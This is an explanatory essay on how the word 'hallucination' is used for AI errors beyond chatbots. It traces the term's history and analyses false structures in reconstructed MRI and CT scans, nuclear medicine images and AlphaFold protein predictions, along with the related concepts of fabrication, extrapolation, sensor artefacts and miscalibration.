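# The concept of AI hallucination beyond text generation

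## What the word means in text models, and how it spread

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination usually means a false or unsupported statement that a language model produces in fluent, assured prose. Familiar examples from chatbots such as ChatGPT include an invented court case and a biography that names the wrong prize. Engineers, companies and journalists also apply the word to errors in other software, including programs that reconstruct medical scans, predict the shapes of proteins, forecast the weather, estimate distances from a photograph, steer cars or watch school corridors for guns. These programs work in different ways and fail for different reasons, so using one word for all their errors can obscure which error occurred and how to fix it.

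### Errors of fact and errors of faithfulness

A language model is a generative model, which produces structured outputs, such as text, images or molecules, by sampling from a learned distribution. Engineers train it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. To answer a question, the trained model assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers on different runs. No step checks whether the text is true, and a false sentence can be very probable if it resembles many true ones.

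In the IBM article *What are AI hallucinations?*, Chrystal R. China (2023) gives the standard meaning: outputs that "sound plausible but are factually wrong, irrelevant or entirely fabricated". One of her examples is "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911 for discovering gravity waves". This is a factual error because it contradicts what happened in the world. Curie received the physics prize in 1903, for research on radioactivity, and her 1911 prize was in chemistry.

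The other kind of error is judged against a text that the user has supplied. Suppose someone asks a model to summarize a news report about a warehouse fire that injured three people. If the summary puts the number of injured at five, it contradicts the report. If it adds that the police suspect arson, and the report never mentions the police, it goes beyond the report. Researchers who study automatic summaries call the contradiction an intrinsic hallucination and the addition an extrinsic one. *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024), a survey of definitions, lists several versions of this distinction. Ji and colleagues (2023) define extrinsic output as whatever a reader cannot verify from the source. Maynez and colleagues (2020) had defined the terms a little differently, attributing intrinsic errors to misusing information in the document and extrinsic errors to ignoring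 the document.

A sentence can meet one of these standards and fail the other. If the police really do suspect arson, the added sentence is true but still an extrinsic hallucination. Or if the reporter miscounted and the fire injured seven people, a perfectly faithful summary contains a factual error.

Chrystal China describes "contextual" hallucinations, in which a model departs from a document or database it should rely on, but her real-world example fits this description poorly. Google's AI Overview, a feature that writes answers above search results, advised putting nontoxic glue in pizza sauce. The system gave this bad advice because it followed its source, a joke that someone posted on Reddit in 2013.

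Researchers have not settled on one definition of hallucination. Maleki and colleagues searched fourteen databases for work from January 2013 to October 2023 and found 3,753 matching records. They kept the 333 that defined hallucination for language models or adopted a definition from a paper they cited. Of these, 88 came from academic writing and publishing, 82 from health, and only four from machine translation. Some of the definitions compare an output with the source document, some with established fact, and some with the training data. One, from translation research, covers any output that contains more information than a reference translation. Teams using different definitions can therefore report different hallucination rates for the same outputs.

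The wordings in the survey's appendix are better evidence than its summaries, because the team had ChatGPT 3.5 extract the key points of each group of definitions. The wordings show real disagreement, but only about text, because the survey left out face hallucination and other senses of the word. Several of the surveyed papers also propose replacing "hallucination" with another term.

### How the word spread

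The oldest English sense of "hallucinate" is to go astray or be mistaken. Grammarphobia (2023), a blog on the history of English usage, finds this sense in a satirical poem of 1540 and traces the verb to the Latin *alucinari*, to wander in mind or talk idly. The sense of perceiving what is not there came about a century later. In 1646 the physician Thomas Browne used "hallucination" for vision that receives its objects erroneously. Computer scientists who later adopted the word could therefore draw on two meanings, a mistake and a perception without an object.

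Vision researchers were using the term by the 1970s or before. In a tribute to Max Clowes, a British computer vision pioneer who died in 1981, the philosopher Aaron Sloman (2001) recalls that Clowes had defended the slogan "Perception is controlled hallucination" in earlier work on human and machine vision. On this view, an image doesn't fully determine the scene, so whoever interprets it has to supply the rest. According to Prospect's *Why I am glad artificial intelligence “hallucinates”*, the term first gained real currency in models of biological neurons, also in the 1970s.

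The first known use of "hallucination" for an error in text processing is from 1982. Pearson (2024), in *Why “Hallucination”?*, found it in Tait's Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Automatic summarising of English texts* (1982). Tait was criticising FRUMP, an early program for parsing text, which looked for matches with patterns it already held. Sometimes it would "see in the incoming text a text which fits its expectations", regardless of the actual words. Tait called this the hallucination of matches. He also complained, as people now do about chatbots, that the program gave no sign that it had run into difficulty. He thought it would probably have been better for it to produce no analysis at all.

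Three years later the word turned up in pattern recognition with the opposite value. Mjolsness (1986), in *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination*, a thesis submitted in September 1985, set out to clean up images of fingerprints. Sweat pores leave holes in the ridges of a print, and smudges join ridges that are really separate. Both produce false branch points and false endings, and branch points and endings are exactly what examiners use to match two prints. Mjolsness planned the work in two stages. First he would build a network that turned random input into clean, plausible, fingerprint-like stripes. Then he would modify it so that a real but noisy print produced a nearby clean one. He named the first stage "hallucination", and it was a goal. A network that could produce only fingerprint-like patterns had, as he put it, the right "vocabulary" of outputs. (The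 second stage succeeded for one-dimensional slices of a print, but he did not get a satisfactory two-dimensional network.)

Most popular histories start with the favourable use of the word in *Hallucinating Faces* (Baker and Kanade, 2000). Surveillance cameras often capture faces as a few hundred pixels, and Baker and Kanade wanted to enlarge such images four to eight times in each direction. When a picture of 24 by 32 pixels is enlarged to 96 by 128, each known pixel is the average of sixteen unknown ones. Infinitely many sets of sixteen numbers share the same average, so the small picture is not enough to determine which large picture is right. At eightfold enlargement, there are sixty-four unknown pixels for each known one.

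Their way out was a prior, which is what a model assumes about likely outputs before it looks at the particular input. Write L for the small picture and H for a candidate large one. The algorithm looks for the H that minimises

−ln P(L | H) − ln P(H)

The first term is small when averaging H back down reproduces L. Many candidates for H do this, so the algorithm uses the second term, the prior, to choose among them. Baker and Kanade learned the prior from photographs of faces. At each position, the algorithm finds the training face whose coarse structure there best matches the input. It copies that face's fine changes in brightness, then favours large pictures that show the same changes. If an eyebrow is a grey smudge in the small picture, the detail of the sharp eyebrow in the large one comes from a different photograph.

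In a test on 100 faces, the method beat cubic B-spline interpolation, a standard technique that fits smooth curves between pixels and uses no knowledge of faces. With about 5,000 training samples, it did worse than interpolation on almost none of the faces. These results may slightly overstate how well the method works. The database held 596 photographs of 278 people, so the training set could have included another photograph of the person in the test photograph, and Baker and Kanade do not mention removing it.

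They also tried 50 miscellaneous images, mostly outdoor scenes, on which the algorithm did worse than plain interpolation. Landscapes are out-of-distribution (OoD) for a model trained on faces, meaning that its training data did not cover that kind of input. The prior that improves images of faces makes other images worse, because the algorithm still adds fine facial detail.

"The additional pixels are, in effect, hallucinated", they wrote, referring to all the added pixels, both accurate and inaccurate. They acknowledged that eyebrows and lips appeared in the output although "there is little evidence for them in the input", and that the enlargement added no new information. Yet they expected that people asked whether they had seen the face before would answer much more confidently from the enlarged picture. They listed this as a benefit, though anyone who worries about fluent chatbots would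 see it as the danger.

Baker and Kanade point out that their face algorithm is deterministic and takes the best match each time, unlike a related method for synthesising textures that sampled at random. In today's terms it was a regressor, a model that gives a single best estimate of one or more numerical values, in this case the brightnesses of 12,288 pixels. Restricting "hallucination" to generative models would therefore exclude one of the word's founding uses. Two years later, their *Limits on Super-Resolution and How to Break Them* (2002) made the word a technical name for a class of methods, "hallucination or recogstruction" algorithms, which recognise local features and then enhance them. Baker and Kanade applied their own to printed text as well as faces.

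The word came to describe a fault during the 2010s, though in 2015 it was not yet consistently negative. Undark's *ChatGPT Isn’t ‘Hallucinating.’ It’s Bullshitting* (2023) recalls that the press rarely wrote about DeepDream, a Google program that produced psychedelic pictures, without using the word. Also in 2015, Andrej Karpathy, later a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in a blog post that text models could "hallucinate" plausible web addresses and mathematical proofs. Pearson reports that a 2018 paper on machine translation by researchers working with Google used the word and warned that even occasional hallucinations could make users lose trust in a system.

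Maleki and colleagues describe a similar shift in computer vision. In research on image captioning and on attacks that fool object detectors, "hallucination" came to mean an object that is not in the picture, or one that the software puts in the wrong place because such objects usually appear there. They also cite two 2017 papers on fluent but wrong output, one of them on translation. Those papers are weaker evidence for the history of the word because Maleki and colleagues themselves interpret the errors as hallucination. By 2020, "hallucination" was a common term in summarization research, and researchers had divided it into subtypes.

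Maleki and colleagues found hardly any definitions outside computer science that predate ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022. Within about a year of the release, two dictionaries had made "hallucinate" their word of the year. Cambridge English's *‘Hallucinate’ is Cambridge Dictionary’s Word of the Year 2023* (2023) announced a new sense for AI and false information, alongside the older sense of seeming to see or hear what does not exist. Dictionary.com's definition, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *‘Hallucinate’ Is Dictionary.com’s Word of the Year for 2023* (2023), is more exact. It requires the output to be false, presented as fact, and "contrary to the intent of the user". By that definition, an invented court case is a hallucination if a lawyer asked for a real case, but not if a novelist asked for a fictional one.

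Tait's thesis used the word for a fault in text processing nearly three years before Mjolsness used it for fingerprints, which contradicts the account that it began as praise in image research and crossed over to text as criticism. Pearson treats text and images as two separate lineages and sees little sign that the image sense ever crossed into text research. Image researchers did use the word for decades before chatbots made it famous, so applying it to a scan or a photograph is partly a return to an older use. Applying it to forecasts, alarms and diagnoses is newer, and in those cases a program may have produced only a number or a label.

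### The widest use

Google Cloud's *What are AI hallucinations?*, a glossary page for the company's customers, applies the word beyond text models. It defines hallucinations as "incorrect or misleading results that AI models generate" and gives three main examples: a weather model that predicts rain when there is none in the forecast, a fraud detector that flags a legitimate transaction, and a cancer detector that misses a tumour.

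These examples belong together only because the definition is so broad. The fraud detector and the cancer detector are classifiers, programs that assign each input one of a fixed set of labels, usually with a score. A fraud detector might have two labels, "fraudulent" and "legitimate", and attach a score of 0.93 to the first. It can choose the wrong label, but it cannot invent a third label or a transaction that never took place. The flagged payment is a false positive, a report that something is present when it is not. The missed tumour is the reverse, because the program added nothing to the scan and failed to detect something real.

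Google Cloud's rain example is also odd because it compares the prediction with another forecast, when the natural comparison would be the actual weather. Even a dry day would be little evidence that the prediction was wrong if the model had given rain a 70% chance, since three in ten such days should be dry.

With a definition this wide, "hallucination" means "error", which is very close to its sense in 1540. This is a problem because different errors need different fixes, and the fixes the page recommends suit different kinds of system. One is to penalise extreme predictions during training. Another is to give the model a template with a title, an introduction, a body and a conclusion, which may help a program that writes reports but cannot help one that looks for tumours.

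Chrystal China tries to use the word more narrowly, for a type of mistake in which a system confidently generates false or fabricated information. She counts a mislabelled image as an ordinary mistake. Yet when she explains why hallucinations matter, her first example is of a medical model mislabelling an image by identifying a harmless skin lesion as malignant.

### Four failures behind a false report

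More specific words than "hallucination" are available, and a small example can introduce them. Suppose a security camera system logs a single line reporting a person in a room, with 95% confidence, but the room is empty. Several different things could have gone wrong.

The system may have filled in something it could not see. Part of the room is hidden behind a screen, and the software includes a generative model that completes hidden areas. It has drawn a standing figure there, with a coat and a posture. This is fabrication, which means specific, plausible content that the input does not support and that does not exist in the world. If someone really had been standing behind the screen, the figure would have been a lucky guess, still unsupported by the image but not a fabrication. To tie the output more closely to the evidence, engineers can make the system mark hidden areas as unknown,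 keep completed areas from triggering the alarm, or put a second camera on the other side of the screen.

Or there may be a mannequin in the room. The camera recorded it correctly and the software didn't invent an object, but the training pictures included people and furniture and no mannequins, so "person" was the closest label available. This is extrapolation, which means making predictions for inputs unlike those in the training data. Extrapolation often works, and it counts as a failure here only because the answer was wrong. The solution is to add mannequins to the training data, or to add a check that recognises unfamiliar inputs and passes them to a human guard. A second camera wouldn't help, since it would film the same mannequin from another angle.

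A third possibility is that somebody walked past in the corridor and their reflection fell on the lens, so the image that reached the model really did contain the shape of a person. This is a sensor artefact, a false signal that arises in the measuring device or its surroundings before any model receives the data. Fixing it means fitting a lens hood, moving the camera or comparing its picture with another sensor's. Retraining the model to ignore faint human shapes might stop these false alarms, but might also make it miss real people in poor light.

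There are other ways to be wrong besides these three. The software may have mistaken a coat on a chair for a person even though the lens was clean, the coat was in full view, and its training included thousands of coats and chairs. Every classifier makes some errors like this on familiar material, and "false positive" is an adequate name for them. Many missed tumours are likewise ordinary false negatives.

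Miscalibration differs from all of these because it concerns the 95% confidence, not why the system reported a person in the room. It is a mismatch between how confident a system says it is and how often it is right over many predictions. A system is well calibrated if, among all the reports it makes with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. Suppose the security company checks 1,000 logged reports of a person at 95% confidence. A calibrated system would have been right about 950 times. If this one was right 600 times, a guard who trusts the number expects 50 false alarms and gets 400.

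The empty room alone cannot show miscalibration, because a perfectly calibrated system is wrong in one out of twenty of the reports it makes with 95% confidence, and this may have been one of those. Twenty reports provide much more evidence. If the true error rate were 5% and the reports were independent, the chance of eight or more false reports among twenty would be about three in a million. Miscalibration is therefore a property of a set of predictions, and nobody can diagnose it from one incident.

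Engineers correct this overconfidence by comparing past scores with what guards found in the rooms, then rescaling the scores to match, so that a 95% score might become 60%. They don't need to change the lens, the training pictures or the part of the model that finds people. The system will still report a person in the empty room, but the guard can use the corrected score to decide whether to check.

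## Medical scans: false structures in reconstructed images

MRI and CT scanners record measurements, and a computer reconstructs the image from them. In CT, each measurement is the total absorption of X-rays along one line through the body. In MRI, each measurement is the strength of one wave-like pattern of light and dark across the whole image, and the computer adds these patterns together to produce the image.

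Scanners often collect incomplete data to save time or reduce radiation. An MRI scanner gathers data line by line at a rate fixed by its hardware, so the main way to shorten a scan is to collect fewer lines. Shorter scans are more comfortable and give the patient less time to move and blur the image. In CT, taking fewer X-ray views lowers the dose. But if an MRI scanner collects only a quarter of the data for a 256 by 256 pixel image, the computer must find 65,536 unknown values from 16,384 measurements.

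Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction*, describe the usual way round this. The computer looks for the image x that minimises

‖Ax − y‖² + λR(x)

Here y is the measured data, and A is a mathematical model of the scanner that predicts the data any candidate image would produce. As in Baker and Kanade's method for enlarging faces, the first term penalises a mismatch with the data and the second is the prior. λ sets the weight of the prior. Engineers used to write priors for MRI by hand, for example by favouring images made of smooth patches. Neural networks now learn them from thousands of earlier scans.

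Suppose an image has two pixels and the scanner measures only their sum. The true image is (5, 5), so the measurement is 10. If the software returns (9, 1), the image is wrong but fits the measurement exactly, since 9 + 1 = 10. The error, (4, −4), lies in the null space, the set of changes to an object that leave its measurements unchanged. For this scanner, the null space consists of all pairs of the form (t, −t). Checking the image against the data cannot reveal such an error, because the data would be the same with or without it. In the MRI example above, the null space has at least 49,152 dimensions, so there are at least that many independent ways to change the image without changing any measurement.

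A radiologist looking at (9, 1) would see a bright spot on the left, which came from the prior. The spot is a fabrication because the patient doesn't have it and an even grey would fit the reading of 10 equally well.

### Separating errors of the prior from errors of the scanner

*On Hallucinations in Tomographic Image Reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2021) builds a formal definition on this idea. It reserves "hallucination" for false features that come from the prior and that the measurements could not have produced. To find them, it splits every image into a measurement component, which the data determine, and a null component, which the data leave open. If a scan measures only the average of two pixels, the measurement component is that average repeated in both pixels, and the null component is the remainder, so (9, 1) = (5, 5) + (4, −4).

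They also need a comparison image that involves no prior. They get it from the pseudo-inverse, a standard matrix operation that turns the data into an image and sets the null component to zero. Given only that two pixels sum to 10, it produces (5, 5). A truncated version of the operation ignores measurements so weak that noise would swamp them, and treats the corresponding part of the image as unmeasured.

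Write θ for the true image, θ̂ for the reconstruction and θ̂_tp for the truncated pseudo-inverse image, with subscripts for the two components. The definitions are then

measurement-space hallucination map = θ̂_meas − θ̂_tp

null-space hallucination map = 1(θ̂_null) ⊙ (θ̂_null − θ_null)

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The factor 1(θ̂_null) equals 1 where the reconstruction's null component is non-zero and 0 elsewhere. Bhadra and colleagues included it so that the pseudo-inverse image, which uses no prior, never counts as containing hallucinations.

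Suppose noise makes the two-pixel scanner read 11 instead of 10, and the software returns (9.5, 1.5). The pseudo-inverse gives (5.5, 5.5), which is also the measurement component of the reconstruction, so the measurement-space map is zero. The null-space map is (4, −4). An ordinary error map, which subtracts the true image from the reconstruction, gives (4.5, −3.5). The remaining difference, (0.5, 0.5), came from the noise, and neither the measurement-space map nor the null-space map includes it. The result would be the same if the reading were 11 because engineers had the wrong model of the scanner. In both cases, the ordinary error map combines this error with the null-space error.

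Unlike the measurement-space map, the null-space map can't be computed without knowing the true image, so it isn't available for a patient who has had only the shortened scan. The separation is also less clean in practice than in the example. Bhadra and colleagues acknowledge that noise can affect the measurement-space map, but they attribute errors in the null space solely to the prior. That seems a little too strong, because a neural network estimates the null component from the measured data, so noise can cause errors there too.

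### Methods with and without training data

Bhadra and colleagues tried their maps on simulated MRI scans with a third of the usual data, comparing three methods. The first was a U-Net, a common type of neural network for images, trained on 2,500 images of adult brains. The second, PLS-TV, uses no neural network and has a handwritten prior that favours flat patches with sharp edges. The third, the deep image prior, fits an untrained network to each scan separately. The test images were 69 more adult brains and 69 out-of-distribution images, which came from different scanners and showed the brains of children who had had surgery for epilepsy.

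All three methods produced hallucinations in the paper's sense. To measure how bad they were, the team picked out the regions where each method's null-space map showed large, coherent errors, and compared those regions with the true image. They used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch for brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 when they are identical. The median scores were:

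| Test images | U-Net | PLS-TV | Deep image prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults (familiar) | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Children (unfamiliar) | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

On familiar images, the two methods without training data did worse than the U-Net, mostly because they smoothed away fine structures that it recovered. On unfamiliar images, the U-Net lost nearly all its advantage and produced some distinct false structures that the other two did not. This looks like a failure of extrapolation, although the experiment can't show whether the children's anatomy or the different scanners caused it. The scores are also not strictly comparable, because each method has its own set of flagged regions.

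One false structure appeared in the adult images from all three methods, but Bhadra and colleagues did not count it as a hallucination. It came from errors they had deliberately added to the simulated measurements, so it was a sensor artefact, comparable to a false echo in a car's radar. Someone looking only at the finished image could not have known where it came from.

### False vessels with high scores

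The second fastMRI challenge, a 2020 contest, tested more realistic scans and much stronger software. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 submissions from eight groups. The organisers had complete data for 894 brain scans but gave entrants only a quarter or an eighth of the data for each scan. One track used scanners from manufacturers absent from the training data. The organisers used SSIM scores to choose three finalists in each of three tracks. Six radiologists then ranked the finalists on 18 cases by how well their images showed disease, using the complete scans for comparison.

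SSIM was a fairly good guide to overall quality. In 16 of the 18 cases, the finalist with the highest score was also the radiologists' favourite. But the radiologists noticed hallucinations in all three tracks. With a quarter of the data, two finalists produced a few false blood vessels near a region where magnetic distortion had spoiled the signal. Other reconstructions made an abnormality look like a normal structure, such as a vessel or a sulcus (a groove in the brain's surface). In at least one case, an artefact seems to have formed partway through the network before later layers reshaped it to look like normal anatomy.

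These images had high SSIM scores, which is possible because the score is an average over the whole image. A false feature of 10 by 10 pixels covers about 0.1% of a 320 by 320 image. Even if the patches in and around it look nothing like the true image, the average falls by less than 0.01, which was the gap between the highest and lowest of the best four entries at fourfold acceleration (0.955 to 0.965). *Complexities of deep learning-based undersampled MR image reconstruction*, a later review, warns that disease could lie in the last 5% that does not match. The warning is fair, though an SSIM of 0.95 doesn't mean that 95% of the pixels are right.

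Muckley and colleagues do not report how often hallucinations occurred, and they knew of no automatic way to count them. The radiologists could spot hallucinations because they had the complete scan for comparison, which a hospital using the software to save time does not have.

### Is an erased lesion a hallucination?

Muckley and colleagues use "hallucination" for abnormalities that vanish as well as for vessels that appear. Bhadra and colleagues' definition usually covers both too, except, oddly, when the null component of the reconstructed image is zero. Suppose the true image is (9, 1) and the bright pixel is a tumour. A method that returns (5, 5) has erased the tumour, but the null component of its image is zero, so the null-space map is zero and there is no hallucination under this definition. A method that returns (5.1, 4.9) produces a nearly identical image and has erased the tumour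 almost as thoroughly, but its map is (−3.9, 3.9), which counts as a hallucination.

Nuclear medicine uses PET and SPECT scanners to show where a radioactive tracer collects in the body, and hospitals can use AI to clean up noisy low-dose images. In *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging*, known as the DREAM report, Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2026) find that existing definitions of hallucination contradict one another. They recommend a narrow definition, limited to "AI-fabricated abnormalities or artifacts" that look realistic and plausible but depart from anatomical or functional truth. This excludes erased lesions and other errors, for which they borrow terms from psychology. An erased lesion or a uniform shift in brightness is an "illusion", because the software has misinterpreted something that was there. A wildly implausible error,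 such as an extra organ, is a "delusion".

The definition fits most of their examples. In one, software that generated a PET image from an MRI scan added glucose uptake in a brain region where it could suggest Alzheimer's disease. But in another, software overestimated the tracer in a SPECT image and produced "false-negative perfusion". A false negative hides an abnormality, so by their own scheme it should be an illusion.

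Fabrication and omission are hard to separate in images because every pixel must have some value. A written summary can leave out a sentence without replacing it, but a program that removes a lesion from a scan has to fill the space. If it fills the space with a sulcus that the patient doesn't have, it has both hidden a lesion and fabricated a sulcus. If it fills the space with smooth grey, the image has lost detail without gaining any specific false content, and "missed lesion" is a better description.

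Erasing a real lesion may well be worse for patients than adding a false one. A follow-up scan can show that a tumour was false, but nobody has a reason to order one when the image looks clean. The DREAM report proposes using measures of hallucination to set minimum standards, such as the lowest dose at which AI clean-up is acceptable. Because the narrow definition of hallucination excludes erased lesions, a program could meet such a standard while erasing them, unless hospitals counted those errors separately.

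Measuring even the narrow kind is difficult at present. Xia and colleagues know of no collection of nuclear medicine images with the hallucinations marked, and they warn that experienced readers may miss hallucinations when they have no reference image. Some of the statistical comparisons they review would also react to omitted lesions and shifts in brightness. (Nor is the word established among regulators: they note that the US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled devices does not mention it.)

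### CHEM: a score based on unusually large errors

In *CHEM*, Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues (2025) ask whether an error is too large to be noise, rather than what was added or removed. Their Conformal Hallucination Estimation Metric first breaks images into wavelets, small patterns that each describe detail of a certain size and direction at a certain place. This turns an image into a list of coefficients, each giving the strength of one pattern. A false edge or blob changes a few coefficients a lot, while noise changes many coefficients a little.

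The next step is to find out how large the model's errors usually are. The team runs it on a set of calibration images for which they know the truth, and gives each coefficient a margin R wide enough to contain the true value 99% of the time. On new test images, again with known truth, the score for a coefficient is

min{ max(|predicted − true| − R, 0), θ }

where θ is a cap that stops one huge error from dominating. If the model predicts 0.8, the true value is 0.1 and the margin is 0.5, the error is 0.7 and the score is 0.2. An error of 0.4 would score zero. Averaging over coefficients and images gives the score for the model.

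Li and colleagues tested CHEM on galaxies and ordinary photographs, not on medical scans. They trained several networks to sharpen blurred telescope images of galaxies. A U-Net with 7.8 million parameters produced visible false textures. Learnlets, a network with only about 22,000 parameters, had a similar average squared error but a much better CHEM score. After a certain point in the U-Net's training, its training error kept falling while its hallucination score rose. Among the models that enlarged photographs fourfold, a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise step by step, had the best average squared error but a weaker CHEM score. These results support the lesson of the fastMRI challenge that an average score can improve while false detail gets worse.

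It is less clear that CHEM and the null-space map measure the same thing. On one galaxy image, the team compared the 1% of pixels that each method flagged most strongly. The two sets shared only about 6% to 10% of their pixels, though this was 6 to 11 times the overlap expected by chance. The null-space map was spread over roughly half of the image, and CHEM over about 2%.

Part of the reason is that CHEM counts any error that is large enough, whatever its cause. That includes an erased galaxy or a false structure due to a telescope fault. Another problem is that each model gets its own margins. If a model often makes large errors in a certain coefficient, its margin there is wide, and the score ignores most of those errors. On images like the calibration set, only about 1% of true values can fall outside the margins for any model, however bad it is. CHEM is therefore better at detecting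 rare, surprising errors than frequent ones. It also needs the true image, so it can help a laboratory choose between models but can't help a doctor check a particular scan.

### Why familiar scans are not safe

*The troublesome kernel* (2020), by Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, later published in *SIAM Review*, gives mathematical reasons to doubt that more varied training data would solve the problem the U-Net had with the children's brains. ("Kernel" is another name for the null space.) The paper proves that any reconstruction method that performs too well on one image can wrongly transfer details from it to another, whether or not the method uses a neural network.

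Suppose the training data for the two-pixel scanner include both a healthy patient, (5, 5), and a patient with a tumour, (9, 1). Both give a reading of 10, so a deterministic method must return the same image for both. If it returns (9, 1), it is correct for the sick patient but shows a tumour in the healthy one. If it returns (5, 5), it misses the tumour. A compromise of (7, 3) is wrong by 2 in each pixel for both patients. More training examples of either kind would not help, because the reading does not contain the information that distinguishes the patients.

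In practice, the two measurements may differ very slightly, and a network could use that difference to tell the images apart, but its output would then be sensitive to noise. Suppose the sick patient is really (9.01, 1), which gives a reading of 10.01. A network could learn to return the tumour at 10.01 and the healthy image at 10.00, and it would be right about both, but noise of 0.01 would be enough to make a tumour appear or disappear. Gottschling and colleagues prove more generally that methods that perform too well on two or more images can hallucinate or become unstable. They also show that these failures, where they occur, are not rare, and that standard training may encourage them.

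*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory and worked out how large the false details can be. For a given set of measurements, the result depends on the distance, here called D, between the two most different realistic images that fit the data to within the noise. If a method always returns realistic images that fit the data, it cannot add a false detail larger than D. But if it also gives nearly the same answer every time, then for at least one possible patient it will produce a false detail, of any size up to half of D. These limits apply equally to handwritten priors and to diffusion models. The DREAM report's restriction of the word "hallucination" to AI is therefore a choice about scope with no basis in the mathematics.

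"Detail" here means any difference between two realistic images, so removing a tumour counts as much as adding one. How much the result matters in a hospital depends on D. If every realistic brain image that fits the data looks the same to a radiologist, the unavoidable errors are harmless, which is why shortened scans can work. D is hard to estimate because it depends on which images count as realistic, and a finite collection of scans can miss the rare patient who differs most from the others. Iagaru and colleagues let experts decide how large a difference must be to count, since hallucination is "a fuzzy concept itself".

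Reducing D means changing what the scanner measures. If the two-pixel scanner also measured the left pixel alone, it could tell the two patients apart. Iagaru and colleagues present a clinical study of Deep Resolve Boost, commercial software for faster MRI, as evidence that hallucinations are common. In the study, 94.5% of the accelerated sequences had good or fair image quality, but 84.8% contained new artefacts. The 84.8% covers new artefacts of every kind, and the scans were faster as well as AI-processed, so it doesn't show how many came from the prior. In two patients, the new artefacts were spots in the temporal lobes that could have been mistaken for disease. The investigators ruled out lesions there by checking other images from the same examinations, including high-resolution 3D ones.

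## Protein structures: the same task with and without sampling

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and many proteins work only once the chain has folded into a particular three-dimensional shape. Finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold programs predict it from the order of the amino acids. AlphaFold 2 (2020) makes a single best estimate. AlphaFold 3 (2024) samples its answer from a learned distribution, and its developers describe hallucination as a problem that came with this change. Comparing the two programs therefore helps to show how sampling relates to the use of the word "hallucination". The comparison is not a controlled experiment, though, because AlphaFold 3 differs in other ways too, including its ability to predict how proteins bind to DNA, drugs and metal ions.

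### How the two programs produce a structure

Both programs begin by comparing the protein with related proteins. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they are probably close together in the folded protein. A second part of the program, the structure module, turns clues like this into atomic coordinates.

AlphaFold 2's structure module is a regressor. It returns one set of coordinates, and training adjusts the network to bring them closer to the experimentally determined structure.

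AlphaFold 3 uses a diffusion model instead. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) describe adding random noise to the atoms' positions in known structures and training the network to recover the true positions. The network learns fine details, such as the angles between bonds, when the noise is slight, and the overall layout when it is heavy. To make a prediction, the program starts from random positions and removes the noise step by step, so a different random start can lead to a different structure.

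Each of these structures has sharp local detail, even where the predicted positions are uncertain. This made AlphaFold 3 simpler to train, because it did not need the carefully tuned penalties that AlphaFold 2 used to discourage chemically impossible shapes.

### Regions with no fixed shape

Some stretches of protein, called intrinsically disordered regions, never settle into one stable shape under normal conditions in the body. They are useful, for example in signalling within cells, and they are common. According to *Comparative evaluation of AlphaFold2 and disorder predictors for prediction of intrinsic disorder*, about a third of proteins in eukaryotes (organisms such as animals, plants and fungi) have a disordered region more than 30 amino acids long.

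No single set of coordinates can be right for such a region, but both programs have to put every atom somewhere. AlphaFold 2 often produces a pattern that *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* (Williams, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls "barbed wire". The chain runs in wide loops that touch almost nothing else, with bond angles and twists that are very rare in real proteins. A biologist who knows the pattern can see at once that the prediction is unusable.

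AlphaFold 3 may predict a neat helix in the same place. Abramson and colleagues call this hallucination: "the model may invent plausible-looking structure even in unstructured regions". In one example, experimenters could not locate 1,854 amino acids in a nuclear pore complex (a large assembly that controls traffic in and out of the cell nucleus), and AlphaFold 3 filled some of the disordered regions with ordered structure. Such a helix is a fabrication because it is specific and plausible, but the sequence does not support it and the real protein has no stable helix there.

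### Why the two kinds of model err differently

A much simpler prediction task shows why. Suppose an atom is at position +1 in half of all cases and at −1 in the other half, and the input gives no clue which. If a model always answers c, its average squared error is

½(1 − c)² + ½(−1 − c)² = 1 + c²

The error is smallest when c = 0, where it equals 1. A regressor trained on squared error therefore learns to predict 0, a position the atom never occupies.

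A sampler that has learned the distribution perfectly outputs +1 or −1 at random. Half the time it is right and the squared error is 0, and half the time it is off by 2 and the squared error is 4. Its average squared error is therefore 2, twice the regressor's, even though the atom could really be at either position.

Barbed wire resembles the answer 0 in that real proteins don't look like it. The resemblance is rough, because AlphaFold 2's training objective is more complicated than squared error. AlphaFold 2's low-confidence predictions also aren't all barbed wire. Williams and colleagues found "pseudostructure" among them, such as stretched helices without most of their usual hydrogen bonds, and some well-packed folds that were nearly right.

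The example explains why a sampler's errors look real, but not why AlphaFold 3 would generate compact structure in a disordered region. A perfect sampler would produce loose, varied shapes there. Experiments often cannot locate atoms that keep moving, so published structures tend to leave disordered regions out. The likely reason for the error is that the network was therefore trained mostly on folded protein. If so, the fabrication results from a failure to extrapolate.

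Abramson and colleagues acknowledge that repeated sampling from AlphaFold 3 also does not reproduce the range of shapes a protein takes in solution. The protein cereblon, for example, is open on its own and closes when certain drugs bind to it, but all ten of their predictions for cereblon on its own were closed.

### The trade-off between accuracy and realism

In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved that the conflict between 0 and ±1 is general. They studied image restoration, which includes sharpening, removing noise and enlarging small pictures. They measured accuracy by the average difference between the restored image and the true one, and realism by how closely the statistics of restored images as a group match those of real images. If the match is perfect, no judge can do better than chance at telling restored images from real ones. In the atom example,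 a judge could always spot the regressor's 0 but could never do better than chance against the sampler.

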